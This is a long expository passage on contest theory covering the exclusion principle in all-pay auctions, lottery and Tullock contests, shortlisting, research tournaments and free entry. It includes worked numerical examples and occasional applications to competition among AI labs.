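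*Rigging the lobbying process* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) introduced this result, the exclusion principle, in a model of lobbying. The law stops a politician from openly selling a favour to the highest bidder, so lobbyists pay indirectly, through campaign contributions. Refunding the losing lobbyists would reveal that the favour had been for sale, so the politician keeps all the contributions. This makes lobbying an all-pay auction in which total effort is the politician's income. To raise the most money, the politician may do best to exclude the lobbyist who values the favour most. This may explain why politicians narrow the candidates for a favour to a few finalists, and it suggests that the keenest candidate may not be among them.

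### Where the extra effort comes from

| | All three admitted | Strongest barred |
|---|---|---|
| Average effort, valuation 100 | 30 | – |
| Average effort, valuation 60 | 18 | 27.5 |
| Average effort, valuation 55 | 0 | 25.2 |
| Total effort | 48 | 52.7 |
| Average best single effort | 36 | 35.9 |
| Average value of the prize to its winner | 88 | 57.7 |
| Average gain, all contestants together | 40 | 5 |

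Barring the strongest contestant removes 30 units of effort. The contestant with a valuation of 60 contributes 9.5 more units because it now always takes part, instead of 60% of the time. The contestant with a valuation of 55, which used to stay out, now takes part 92% of the time and contributes 25.2 units.

The last two rows of the table give another way to understand the result. Total effort equals the prize's value to its winner minus the contestants' total profit. With all three admitted, the prize is worth 88 to its winner on average, but the strongest contestant keeps 40 of that as profit because neither rival can make it exert more effort. Without the strongest contestant, the prize is worth 57.7 to its winner on average, but the remaining two compete away nearly all of that value.

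The organiser can gain from removing the strongest contestant, but the prize then never goes to the contestant who values it most. Platt (2011), in *Contests for Priority Access*, makes the same point about contests in which customers bid to be served first.

Removing the strongest contestant hardly changes the highest individual effort here, so someone who cares only about that effort would have no reason to do it.

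### The condition for exclusion to pay

With valuations v₁ > v₂ > v₃, the two strongest spend (v₂/2)(1 + v₂/v₁) between them. If the organiser bars the first, the same formula applies to the second and third, so exclusion raises total effort when

(v₃/2)(1 + v₃/v₂) > (v₂/2)(1 + v₂/v₁).

Writing s for v₂/v₁ and r for v₃/v₂, and dividing both sides by v₂/2, gives

r + r² > 1 + s.

A small s means the strongest contestant is far ahead, and an r close to 1 means the next two are well matched. In our example s is 0.6 and r is 0.917, so the left side is 1.76 and the right side is 1.6. If the third contestant valued the prize at 40, the left side would be 1.11, and barring the strongest would cut total effort from 48 to 33.3. Barring the strongest would leave total effort unchanged if the third contestant valued the prize at about 51.6.

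The strongest contestant also has to be far enough ahead of the others. If the other two value the prize at 60 and 55, removing the strongest raises total effort only if it values the prize at more than about 79. If it valued the prize at 70, total effort would be 55.7 with all three contestants and 52.7 without the strongest.

However dominant the strongest contestant is, removing them can raise total effort only if the third contestant's valuation of the prize is more than about 62% of the second's (r + r² > 1, where r is the third valuation divided by the second). If the two strongest contestants value the prize equally, removing one of them never raises total effort.

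With more contestants, the organiser may need to bar more than one. Total effort depends only on the two strongest contestants who remain, and any contestant's effort-maximising opponent is the next one down in the ranking. The organiser can therefore compare each pair of neighbours in the ranking, choose the pair that would exert the most total effort, and bar everyone above it. Weaker contestants don't need to be barred because they will stay out anyway.

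Suppose four contestants value the prize at 300, 70, 50 and 49. Total effort is 43.2 from the top pair, 42.9 from the middle pair and 48.5 from the bottom pair. Barring only the strongest contestant would slightly reduce total effort, while barring the two strongest would raise it.

### Why the principle fails in a lottery contest

In a lottery contest with valuations of 100, 60 and 55, barring the strongest contestant cuts total effort from 44.6 to 28.7. The other two raise their combined effort from 19.9 to 28.7, but this makes up for only about a third of the 24.7 that the strongest had contributed.

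Fang showed that the exclusion principle does not apply to lottery contests. When each contestant chooses their best level of effort, an active contestant with valuation v wins with probability 1 − X/v, where X is total effort. These probabilities must add up to 1. Without the strongest contestant, the remaining probabilities would add up to less than 1 at the old level of X, so X must fall to bring the sum back to 1. The same argument applies to any other active contestant, so removing one always lowers total effort.

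The next table gives total effort when the strongest contestant's valuation varies and the other two stay at 60 and 55.

| Strongest contestant's valuation | All-pay auction, all admitted | All-pay auction, strongest barred | Lottery, all admitted | Lottery, strongest barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 55.7 | 52.7 | 40.7 | 28.7 |
| 100 | 48 | 52.7 | 44.6 | 28.7 |
| 200 | 39 | 52.7 | 50.2 | 28.7 |
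| 400 | 34.5 | 52.7 | 53.5 | 28.7 |

As the strongest contestant gets stronger, total effort falls in the all-pay auction and rises in the lottery. An organiser facing a very dominant contestant could therefore get more effort by admitting everyone and adding luck than by barring anyone. When the strongest contestant values the prize at 400, a lottery with all three contestants produces total effort of 53.5, compared with 52.7 from an all-pay auction without the strongest.

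Fang also found that two contestants spend more in total in a lottery than in an all-pay auction when one values the prize more than about 2.4 times as much as the other. Their total in the lottery is v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂), which exceeds the all-pay total when 2v₁² > (v₁ + v₂)², or v₁/v₂ > 1 + √2.

### Contests with some luck, or more than one prize

In the Tullock family, where a higher power means that luck matters less, exclusion starts to pay somewhere between the lottery (a power of 1) and the all-pay auction (an infinite power). With valuations of 100, 60 and 55, total effort is:

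| Power | All admitted | Strongest barred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lottery) | 44.6 | 28.7 |
| 1.2 | 43.8 | 34.4 |
| 1.5 | 50.8 | 42.9 |
| 1.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 |
| 2 or more | 48 | 52.7 |

In this example, excluding the strongest contestant starts to raise total effort at a power of about 1.7. A contest with that power is still quite noisy, since a contestant that exerts twice as much effort as its only rival wins about 76% of the time. The exclusion principle can therefore hold even when the highest effort does not always win.

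The figures for powers of 2 or more rely on a proof by Alcalde and Dahm, reported by Mealem and Nitzan, that in this range there is an equilibrium equivalent to that of the all-pay auction. The third contestant stays out in this equilibrium too. Other equilibria may exist, and nobody had worked out the full set when Mealem and Nitzan wrote.

Mealem and Nitzan also describe a result by Epstein and colleagues that gives the organiser an alternative to exclusion. When two contestants value the prize differently, some power below 2 always draws more total effort than the all-pay auction. In our example, a power of about 1.47 raises the total from 48 to 51.2. That increase is most of what the organiser would gain by barring the strongest contestant.

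Exclusion is also less attractive when coming second is worth something. Platt studies a seller with limited stock who serves customers in order of their bids, so the second-highest bidder can buy whatever the first leaves. In his example with three bidders, excluding one raises the seller's income only when second place is worth fairly little. The seller may also earn more by excluding the weakest bidder than by excluding the strongest.

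### What the organiser must be unable to do

Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, argue that the principle depends critically on the assumption that the politician must give the prize to the highest bidder. They propose instead that the strongest contestant win only if it outspends everyone else by an announced margin. Otherwise the prize goes to the highest of the other bidders. The margin must be smaller than the gap between the two highest valuations (40 in our example).

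The strongest contestant adds the margin to every bid it would have made without the rule. If the margin is 39, it bids between 39 and 99 instead of between 0 and 60. The others face the same odds as before and do not change their bids. Total effort therefore rises by the whole margin, from 48 to 87, and it approaches 88 as the margin approaches 40. If the politician barred the strongest contestant and applied the same rule to the other two, the total would be at most 57.7. Gale and Stegeman prove that under the best version of this rule, barring the strongest contestant never raises total effort.

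However, barring contestants in the middle can raise total effort. If a fourth contestant valued the prize at 10, the politician would do best to admit only the strongest and the weakest, and total effort would approach 95.5. The runner-up is useful mainly as a source of competition, and the margin is a more effective source.

The politician could earn even more by demanding nearly 100 from the strongest contestant and threatening to give the prize to someone else if it refused. But then only that contestant would pay, and it would always win, which would look like a bribe. With the margin rule, the second contestant still wins 30% of the time.

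A minimum bid has a similar effect. *Reserve prices in all-pay auctions with complete information* (Bertoletti, 2016) shows that a version of the exclusion principle still holds when the seller sets a minimum bid, unless the minimum is too high. In our example, a minimum bid of 30 raises total effort to 51 with all three contestants and to 53.4 without the strongest, so exclusion still raises total effort, though by less. At a minimum of 45, total effort is 54.8 with all three and 54.2 without the strongest, so exclusion lowers it. A minimum just under 100 would make the strongest contestant bid almost its full valuation.

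A minimum bid helps the organiser more when the strongest contestant is present, because it rules out the many low bids that contestant would otherwise make. *On the reserve price in all-pay auctions with complete information* (Bertoletti, 2006) concludes that the exclusion principle seems to rely on a seller with weak bargaining power, such as a politician who cannot credibly refuse to award a favour when the bids are low.

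These objections are strong when one person both picks the contestants and decides how to choose the winner, but they matter less when those powers are separate. For example, a competition authority may be able to keep a firm out of a market, but it cannot make customers demand that the leading product beat its rivals by a fixed margin.

### When the organiser or the rivals do not know the valuations

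To apply the principle directly, an organiser has to know who the strongest contestant is. *Banning bidders from all-pay auctions* (Menicucci, 2006) shows that exclusion can increase revenue even without this knowledge. In its model, the bidders know one another's valuations, but the seller does not and cannot tell the bidders apart. If the seller is only slightly uncertain about the valuations, it can sometimes raise more revenue by admitting just two bidders chosen at random.

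A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose each of three bidders has a 95% chance of valuing the prize at 60 and a 5% chance of valuing it at 100. If all of them value it at 60, total effort is 60 whether two or three take part. If exactly one values it at 100, total effort drops to 48 or slightly less, because that bidder discourages the others. The chance of having exactly one such bidder is 13.5% with three bidders and 9.5% with two. Total effort therefore averages 59.0 with two bidders chosen at random and at most 58.7 with all three.

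The gain is small, and it disappears if the chance of a high valuation is 20% instead of 5%, because two or more bidders will then often have high valuations and compete fiercely. In that case, total effort averages 57.8 with two bidders and about 59.5 with three.

Bertoletti (2006), in *A note on the Exclusion Principle*, proves that exclusion does not raise total effort if the seller regards the valuations as independent draws from the same distribution and that distribution has a monotonic hazard rate. This is the hazard rate described earlier for luck, applied to valuations. Bell curves meet the condition, as do distributions in which every valuation in a range is equally likely. The made-up case does not, because valuations cluster at 60, never fall between 60 and 100, and are occasionally 100. Menicucci's result therefore needs a distribution in which most contestants are alike and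 an exceptional one occasionally appears.

Contestants may also be unsure of one another's valuations. Gale and Stegeman note that if the contestants look alike beforehand and their valuations are independent, the organiser should admit as many as possible. If some are known to be stronger on average, the organiser may gain by handicapping them but not by excluding them. In the simplest contest with private valuations, *On the “Exclusion Principle” in all-pay auctions with incomplete information* also finds the reverse of Baye and colleagues' result.

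A dominant contestant discourages its rivals only if they know it is dominant, because rivals who merely suspect it will still compete in the hope that they are wrong.

### Using the principle to lower effort

The same formulas imply that someone who wants less effort can sometimes get it by adding a stronger contestant. Two contestants who value the prize at 60 and 55 spend a total of 52.7 in an all-pay auction. Total effort falls to 48 if a newcomer who values the prize at 100 joins, and to 39 if the newcomer values it at 200.

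A newcomer who is only slightly stronger has the opposite effect. One with a valuation of 65 would raise total effort to 57.7, because it would be a closer match for the contestant at 60 than the one at 55 was. The newcomer lowers total effort only if it values the prize at more than about 79.

There is also a limit to how much a dominant contestant can reduce total effort. In our example, its average effort is 30 however strong it is, so average total effort never falls below 30. The best single effort falls by less than the total. When a contestant with a valuation of 200 joins, the average best effort drops only from 35.9 to 33.

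Removing a contestant can also lower total effort, depending on which one the organiser removes. Barring the contestant with a valuation of 60 from the original three lowers total effort from 48 to 42.6, because the strongest contestant then faces a weaker rival. Barring the one with a valuation of 55 leaves it at 48, and barring the strongest raises it to 52.7.

Most of this advice would backfire in a lottery contest. There, adding a contestant with a valuation of 100 would raise total effort from 28.7 to 44.6, and barring the strongest contestant would lower it more than barring either of the others. Anyone who wants to use a dominant contestant to reduce total effort therefore needs to be fairly sure that effort matters much more than luck in determining who wins.

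Even in an all-pay auction, a dominant contestant may not lower total effort if it spends more than the theory predicts. *Exclusion in the all-pay auction* (Fehr and Schmid, 2017) tested in a laboratory whether excluding the strongest bidder raises total effort. The strongest bidders spent far more than predicted, and total effort was higher with them than without them.

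## How many contestants should an organiser admit?

The politician in the lobbying model wants the highest total effort, but most organisers want something else. A government that needs a new radar will buy one design, so it wants a good one at a low price. A company whose engineers can't solve a problem wants the best idea anyone can offer. A research funder wants to find strong proposals without reading thousands of weak ones. These aims call for different numbers of contestants.

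### Why two firms can be the cheapest choice

Ordinary contracts work badly for research because the sponsor often can't observe how much research a firm does, and a court can't verify how good the result is (Taylor 1995, *Digging for Golden Carrots*). The sponsor can instead promise a fixed prize for the best result. Taylor shows that the sponsor should limit how many firms compete, because each firm does less research as the number of competitors grows.

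Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, argue that for a large class of contests the best number of contestants is two. In their model, firms pay for independent tries at an innovation, each of random quality, and the best result wins. Every try is equally likely to be the best, so a firm's chance of winning is its share of all tries, as in a lottery contest. The quality of the winning result depends only on the total number of tries, so the sponsor wants to buy a given number of tries as cheaply as possible.

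Suppose the sponsor wants 60 tries, each try costs a firm 1, and taking part costs each firm another 2. With two firms, a prize of 120 leads each firm to make 30 tries. Each would gain 28 on average after costs, so the sponsor can charge both an entry fee of 28, which brings its net cost down to 64. With three firms, a prize of 90 is enough, but each firm gains only 8 and the net cost is 66. The sponsor saves 30 on the prize but collects 32 less in entry fees. Its net cost equals the cost of the 60 tries plus every firm's fixed cost, so it wants as few firms as possible, but at least two, because a lone firm would hardly try.

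The difference is larger when firms have different costs. If a try costs the three firms 1, 1.2 and 1.5, the 60 tries cost the sponsor about 81 with the two lowest-cost firms and 105 with all three. The third firm does some of the research at a higher cost, and it will join only if the entry fee is below 2, so a sponsor that charges every firm the same fee must also charge the other two less. Fullerton and McAfee prove that admitting two firms is cheapest as long as the ratio of each firm's cost per try to the average for itself and all lower-cost firms never falls from the lowest-cost firm to the highest.

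The two firms should also be well matched. If each of the second firm's tries cost 3 instead of 1.2, the same 60 tries would cost the sponsor 214.

Che and Gale reach a similar conclusion in *Optimal design of research contests* (2003), which assumes that quality depends on spending and not on luck. They find that the buyer should invite two firms, have them compete in an auction, and handicap the more efficient one if they are unequal. A small field helps because equal firms in an all-pay auction spend the same total on average however many compete, and with two, more of that total goes into the winning design.

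### Finding the best two

A sponsor that doesn't know which firms are best could auction the places. In one common format, the two highest bidders enter and each pays the third-highest bid. Fullerton and McAfee show that this auction can admit the wrong firms.

A firm in this auction bids what a place would be worth if it only just got in, in which case its rival would have lower costs. A firm with a cost of 1 per try that expects such a rival to have a cost of 0.5 would gain 11% of the prize on average. A firm with a cost of 2 that expects its rival to have a cost of 1.8 would gain 22%, so the higher-cost firm bids more. Whether this happens depends on how costs vary across the field.

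The auction fails completely if the firms already have finished designs and can do no more research. A firm that only just got in would have the worse design and would certainly lose, so its place would be worth nothing. If nobody bids anything, the organiser can't use the bids to tell good firms from bad ones.

Fullerton and McAfee propose making every bidder pay its bid, whether or not it gets in, and paying each firm that gets in. The payment to entrants makes a place worth something even to a firm that expects to lose. Better firms then bid more, whatever kind of advantage they have. McAfee (1999), in *Four Issues in Auctions and Market Design*, finds that when governments auction licences to compete in a market, standard auctions also tend to be inefficient.

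### When a larger field is better

In Fullerton and McAfee's model, one firm that makes ten tries is as useful as ten firms that make one each. But a newcomer may approach a problem in a way that the others would not have thought of however hard they worked. In *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (2008), Terwiesch and Xu accept that each contestant makes less effort in a larger field, but show that the greater variety of solutions reduces this loss and sometimes outweighs it.

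In a made-up example, each contestant's result is its effort plus its luck, and the best result wins a prize worth 100. An effort of x costs x²/2. Luck averages zero and follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which very good luck is more common than very bad luck. With a moderate amount of luck, a contestant's chance of winning is e^(x/5) divided by the sum of the same expression for all contestants. If all n of them make the same effort, one more unit of effort raises a contestant's chance by (n − 1)/(5n²). The last unit costs x, so in equilibrium

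x = 20(n − 1)/n².

The winner's luck averages 5 times the natural logarithm of n.

| Contestants | Effort of each | Winner's average luck | Average best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 6.9 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 11.5 | 13.3 |

With ten contestants, each makes about a third of the effort it would make with two, but the best result is more than 50% better. A large field therefore suits problems where nobody knows in advance what will work. If a competent firm can predict what its money will produce, luck matters little, and two firms are probably enough.

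The example also assumes that all contestants are equally able. In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti found that most contestants in 755 software contests responded negatively to added rivals, but the most skilled responded positively.

### Two theorems about shortlists

Some organisers can judge applicants before the contest and admit only the best. Two recent papers reach different conclusions about whether they should. *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) concludes that shortlisting makes every admitted contestant try less, so the organiser should admit everyone. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the best single effort is highest with two contestants and one prize.

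Both papers use the same model. Applicants know their own ability but not each other's. The organiser ranks them, admits a fixed number from the top, and tells those contestants only that they got in. They then compete in an all-pay auction.

The papers disagree because they make different assumptions about what a contestant learns from its own admission. In both, a contestant takes its rivals' admission as a sign that they are strong. In Liu and colleagues' model, the contestant also infers from its own admission that few applicants are stronger than it is, while Sun and colleagues treat the rivals' abilities as independent of the contestant's own admission.

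Suppose three applicants differ in valuation, which is equivalent here to differing in ability. Each valuation is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the organiser admits the top two. An applicant with a valuation of 0.5 has a 25% chance of being the strongest of the three. It has a 75% chance of being admitted, because it gets in unless both of the others are stronger. Once admitted, its chance of being the strongest is 25/75, or one third. Sun and colleagues' formula gives 20%, which can't be right. The applicant can win only if it is admitted, so learning that it was admitted can't reduce its chance of winning below the original 25%.

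The next table gives contestants' efforts under the two assumptions.

| | All three admitted | Top two, Liu and colleagues | Top two, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort if valuation is 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.151 | 0.060 |
| Effort if valuation is 0.9 | 0.486 | 0.591 | 0.434 |
| Average best single effort | 0.333 | 0.425 | 0.291 |

Sun and colleagues mention a contrary earlier result by Moldovanu and Sela, who showed that an organiser can raise the highest effort by splitting a large field at random into two groups and admitting only the strongest contestant from each.

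But Liu and colleagues' formula also fails when there are more applicants. For a contestant that values the prize at 1, it gives spending of 1.13 with five applicants and two places, and 3.7 with a hundred applicants. No contestant would spend more than the prize is worth to it, because it could spend nothing instead. Getting in encourages a weak contestant much more than a strong one, which expected to get in. In a large field, the weak contestant may then want to spend more than the strong one, but the formula assumes that stronger contestants always spend more.

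The paper's largest claims rely on this formula. It claims that the best effort with two contestants grows with the logarithm of the number of applicants. It also claims that an organiser who wants the highest total effort should split the prize money equally among all but one of the admitted contestants and never admit more than about 32% of applicants. Total effort would then grow in proportion to the number of applicants, even though the prize money stayed the same. This is impossible in equilibrium, because contestants would lose more through their effort than they gained from the prizes.

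The same five researchers revised the model in *When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), noting that earlier shortlist models often cannot guarantee that an equilibrium exists. They had in mind platforms such as Kaggle, where AI coding tools have made entering so easy that organisers struggle to evaluate all the submissions. The new model guarantees an equilibrium by having the organiser also announce the ability of the best applicant it rejected. Every admitted contestant then knows that its rivals are above this level, and learns nothing more from its own admission.

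If costs are proportional to effort, one prize and two finalists still maximise the best effort, while total effort is the same for any size of shortlist. In the example with three applicants, admitting two raises the average best effort from 0.333 to 0.354 and leaves total effort at 0.5. As the number of applicants grows, the gain in best effort approaches one third. The two strongest applicants in a large field are almost equal, and they know this from the announcement. They therefore compete like two equal contestants in an all-pay auction, where the winner spends two thirds of the prize's value on average. Without a shortlist, the winner would spend about half.

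This is the most reliable of the three shortlist results, and the paper's numerical experiments suggest that it still holds when the organiser judges ability imperfectly. But the model leaves out luck, so the result doesn't contradict Terwiesch and Xu's case for a large field. It also means that someone who wants to limit the best single effort, such as a regulator worried about the most capable AI system, should be wary of narrowing a race to two well-matched rivals.

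### Deterring weak applicants

An open contest can attract more entries than the organiser can judge. *Temporary exclusion in repeated contests* (Azrieli, 2024) cites a newspaper report on BP's public appeal for ideas to stop the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. About 123,000 people responded, and more than 100 experts reviewed about 43,000 suggestions but found little of use.

Azrieli studies a repeated contest, such as a yearly round of research grants. Each applicant has a new idea every round, and reviewers make mistakes, so even a weak proposal has some chance of funding. The organiser can discourage weak proposals by barring anyone it rejects from the next round.

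If the prize is worth 100 and a rejected application wastes work worth 1, anyone with more than about a 1% chance of success should apply. If rejected applicants are also banned from one round, and lose 20 on average by missing it, only those with a chance above about 17% should apply. With a prize of 1,000, the threshold without a ban falls to 0.1%, but the threshold with a ban stays at about 17% because an applicant now loses about 200 by missing a round. An application fee would have to rise with the prize to keep the threshold steady.

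A ban also removes competitors, which improves everyone else's chances and may encourage weaker applicants. Azrieli proves that the deterrent effect outweighs this encouragement when the prize is large enough. The organiser then receives fewer weak proposals but also misses some of the best ones, because the people with those ideas are banned. Longer bans do not work better, because if they are long enough, so few people can apply that almost every applicant wins, and weak applicants have no reason to hold back.

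## If anyone can enter at a cost, how many do, and how much is spent?

Often no organiser chooses the contestants. Under free entry, anyone who pays the cost of taking part can join, and contestants keep entering until another could not expect to profit. This entry cost differs from effort because it doesn't improve a contestant's chance of winning. Fu, Jiao and Lu (2014), in *Contests with endogenous entry*, give the example of a research company that has to buy laboratory equipment, gather information and turn down other profitable work before it can compete. For an AI lab, the entry cost would be the staff, chips and data it needs to train a model worth comparing with the leaders'. Entry cost and effort are hard to separate here, since a bigger training run also makes a better model.

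### Entry into a lottery contest

In a lottery contest, each of n equal contestants expects a net gain of V/n² before paying the entry cost F. Contestants enter as long as V/n² is at least F, so the number who enter is the largest whole number no greater than √(V/F).

If the prize V is 100 and the entry cost F is 4, five contestants enter. Each spends 16 on effort and has a one-in-five chance of winning, so its expected winnings of 20 leave 4 to cover the entry cost. A sixth contestant would reduce that 4 to about 2.8 each, which is less than the entry cost, so nobody else joins. The five spend 80 on effort and 20 on entry, which uses up the whole prize. Economists call this 100% dissipation.

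The next table shows what happens when only the entry cost changes.

| Entry cost | Contestants | Effort of each | Total effort | Total entry costs | Profit left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 24 | 9.3 |
| 16 | 2 | 25 | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| 30 | 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 30 | 70 |

A higher entry cost reduces the number of contestants and total effort, but each remaining contestant tries harder as long as it has a rival. The last column shows a profit because the number of contestants must be whole. At an entry cost of 8, three contestants make a small profit, but if a fourth entered, all four would make a loss. Once the entry cost exceeds 25, a quarter of the prize, a second contestant cannot recover it, so only one enters and wins with almost no effort.

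The number of contestants depends only on the ratio of the prize V to the entry cost F. If both grow tenfold, five contestants still enter, but they spend 800 on effort in total instead of 80. If the prize grows tenfold and the entry cost 25-fold, only three enter, but each spends 222 instead of 16. In AI, both training costs and the prizes that labs expect have grown. A shrinking number of labs would suggest that costs had grown faster than prizes, but it would not mean that the remaining labs were racing less hard.

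We can also infer the cost of entry from the number of entrants. If five equal contestants have entered a lottery contest, the entry cost must lie between 2.8% and 4% of the prize. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* similarly estimates radio stations' costs in 135 American metropolitan markets from the number of stations, their audiences and advertising prices.

### When is the whole prize used up?

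Richard Posner argued in 1975 that contestants' total spending equals the value of the prize. As *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* explains, his argument depends on free entry. If contestants together spent less than the prize was worth, the profit would attract others until it was gone. Tullock's model, with a fixed number of contestants, usually gave a different total. *Long-run equilibrium and total expenditures in rent-seeking* (Corcoran, 1984) added Posner's assumption of free entry to Tullock's model, letting contestants enter until expected profit reached zero.

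The number who enter also depends on how decisive the contest is. With a power of r in the Tullock rule, Corcoran gives each contestant's profit before any entry cost as

V(n + r − nr)/n².

This equals V/n² when r is 1, and it falls as r rises. With a prize of 100 and an entry cost of 4, the formula gives:

| Power | Contestants | Total effort | Total entry costs | Share of the prize used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
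| 0.5 | 13 | 46.2 | 52 | 98% |
| 1 (lottery) | 5 | 80 | 20 | 100% |
| 1.25 | 3 | 83.3 | 12 | 95% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 75 | 8 | 83% |
| 2 or more | 1 | almost 0 | 4 | 4% |

A noisy contest attracts many contestants who each put in little effort. At a power of 0.5, more than half of their spending goes on entry. If the contest is decisive, it can end up with a single contestant and almost no effort. Posner's claim therefore works best when the entry cost is small compared with the prize and luck matters enough for several contestants to share the gains.

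Even with no entry cost, total effort does not always reach the value of the prize. If the power r is 1 or less, every contestant makes some profit however many there are, so newcomers keep arriving. Corcoran and Karels (1985), in *Efficient rents 1 rent-seeking behavior in the long-run*, note Tullock's point that total effort nevertheless stays below the value of the prize. In a lottery contest it approaches that value as contestants join, but at a power of 0.5 it never reaches half of it. If r is between 1 and 2, profit falls to zero and total effort equals the value of the prize when there are r/(r − 1) contestants, which is three for a power of 1.5. Above 2, the formula gives fewer than two contestants, too few for a contest, so *Free entry and efficient rent seeking* restricts Corcoran's zero-profit result to powers between 1 and 2.

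Higgins, Shughart and Tollison (1985), in *Efficient rents 2 free entry and efficient rent seeking*, argued that if an official fixed the number of contestants to avoid the waste, people would spend resources beforehand on influencing that number. A government that licensed a few AI labs could face the same problem, because companies would lobby for the licences.

They also expected less dissipation if contestants dislike risk. A risk-averse contestant enters only if it expects to gain something on average, so contestants together spend less, on average, than the prize is worth. A higher entry cost strengthens this effect because contestants have more to lose.

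### When candidates enter at random

In an all-pay auction, two equal contestants together spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth, so they can't recover the entry cost. If candidates can see who has already entered, a second one stays out, and the first wins with a token effort. But when candidates decide at the same time, none of them knows which one should enter. They would all lose money on average if they all entered, but any one of them could gain by entering if the others stayed out.

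Higgins and colleagues solve this problem by having each candidate enter with some probability. Fu and colleagues study the same kind of entry when contestants choose their effort without knowing how many others have joined.

Suppose three candidates for a prize of 100 face an entry cost of 4, and each enters with probability q. In an all-pay auction, an entrant that makes no effort wins only if both of the others stay out, which happens with probability (1 − q)². Every amount of effort that an entrant might choose must be equally good, including none, and entering must on average just pay for itself. So

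(1 − q)² · 100 = 4,

which gives q = 0.8. If candidates entered less often than this, one could profit by entering and making no effort at all. Fu and colleagues use that argument to show that 0.8 is the lowest possible probability under any contest success function, when all candidates follow the same strategy and there is a single prize.

On average, 2.4 candidates enter and spend a total of 9.6 on entry. There is a 0.8% chance (0.2³) that nobody enters and the organiser keeps the prize, so the organiser pays out 99.2 on average. Since the candidates break even, they spend the remaining 89.6 on effort.

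Outcomes vary widely around these averages. Each entrant spends about 37 on effort on average. If all three enter, which happens 51% of the time, total spending averages 124, more than the prize is worth. If only one enters, it averages 41. Higgins and colleagues stress that contestants may spend more than the prize in a particular contest, but do not plan to do so on average.

Adding candidates lowers total effort in this contest:

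| Candidates | Chance that each enters | Average number of entrants | Average entry costs | Average total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 1.9 | 7.7 | 92.2 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.4 | 9.6 | 89.6 |
| 10 | 30% | 3.0 | 12.0 | 85.2 |
| Unlimited | almost 0 | 3.2 | 12.9 | 83.1 |

With more candidates, each is less likely to enter, so the chance that nobody enters rises even though the average number of entrants does too. Two entrants would already compete away the prize, and any others mostly add entry costs. Jia and Sun, in *The optimal entry fee-prize ratio in Tullock contests*, also find that a larger pool makes each candidate less likely to enter. As the pool grows without limit, the distribution of the number of entrants approaches a Poisson distribution, which describes how many of a large number of independent, unlikely events happen.

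Raising the entry cost also reduces total effort. If the cost rose from 4 to 16 with three candidates, each would enter 60% of the time and total effort would average 64.8. Fu and colleagues prove that a higher entry cost always lowers the maximum total effort an organiser can get from candidates who all behave alike.

They also find that an organiser should sometimes limit how many candidates it invites, even when all are equally able. If cost is proportional to effort, the organiser should invite two. If each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, the same total effort costs less when more people share it. In an example with 20 possible contestants, a prize of 10 and an entry cost of 1.1, the best number is three when cost rises with effort to the power 1.5, and seven when it rises with the cube of effort.

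### Does free entry attract too many contestants?

An entrant weighs its own gain against its own costs and ignores what it takes from others. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) shows that if an entrant makes existing firms produce less, entry is worth more to the entrant than to society. This business-stealing effect tends to produce too many firms when they all sell the same product, but an entrant that adds variety may benefit customers enough to offset it.

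The lottery contest with an entry cost of 4 is an extreme case of business stealing because the prize is fixed. The fifth contestant just breaks even, but its entry lowers the expected payoff of each of the other four by 2.25. Total spending rises by 9, of which 4 is the newcomer's entry cost and 5 is additional effort.

Whether this is a waste depends on what effort is worth to society. If each unit spent on effort brought society a benefit of 1.3, three contestants would be best, so free entry would bring in two too many. If the benefit were 3, the best number would be seven, and free entry would bring in two too few.

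Competition can lead to too much research or too little. *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) finds that competition in research increases innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society, and that a monopolist may gain by pre-empting potential competitors. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, firms together do too little research however many there are. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras, 2014) proves that free entry attracts too few firms when each newcomer leads the others to produce more. An AI lab that published useful findings might have this effect on its rivals, although faster progress would also bring any dangers sooner.

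Firms may also hold back to let others take the first risk. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that decide when to release an AI technology that could prove unsafe, so entry here means releasing early. If the two technologies are likely to share the same faults and testing before release is imprecise, each firm may prefer to wait and learn from the other's release. Fewer firms may then release early than would maximise their joint profit.

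The opposite can happen when testing is more informative than watching a rival. One firm's early release then makes the other keener to release early too, to avoid losing market share. Here one firm's entry encourages the other's, whereas in a simple free-entry contest each newcomer makes joining less attractive to the next. Choi and colleagues call the result a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. Their model has only two firms, so it can't show how many would join such a race.

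### Entrants with generous backers

So far, all contestants have valued the prize equally and needed to recover their costs. Suppose instead that in a lottery contest with an entry cost of 4, one entrant's backers value winning at 200, while everyone else values it at 100.

Only two ordinary contestants now enter alongside the backed one. Each ordinary contestant spends 16 and wins 20% of the time, just enough to break even. The backed entrant spends 48 and wins 60% of the time. Total effort is 80, the same as with five ordinary contestants, but the largest single effort has tripled from 16 to 48.

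Total effort stays the same because an ordinary contestant's average gain before the entry cost, (V − X)²/V, depends only on its valuation V and total effort X. This gain equals the entry cost of 4 when X is 80. If total effort were lower, another ordinary contestant would join, and if it were higher, one would leave. The backed entrant's effort therefore replaces other contestants' effort instead of adding to it.

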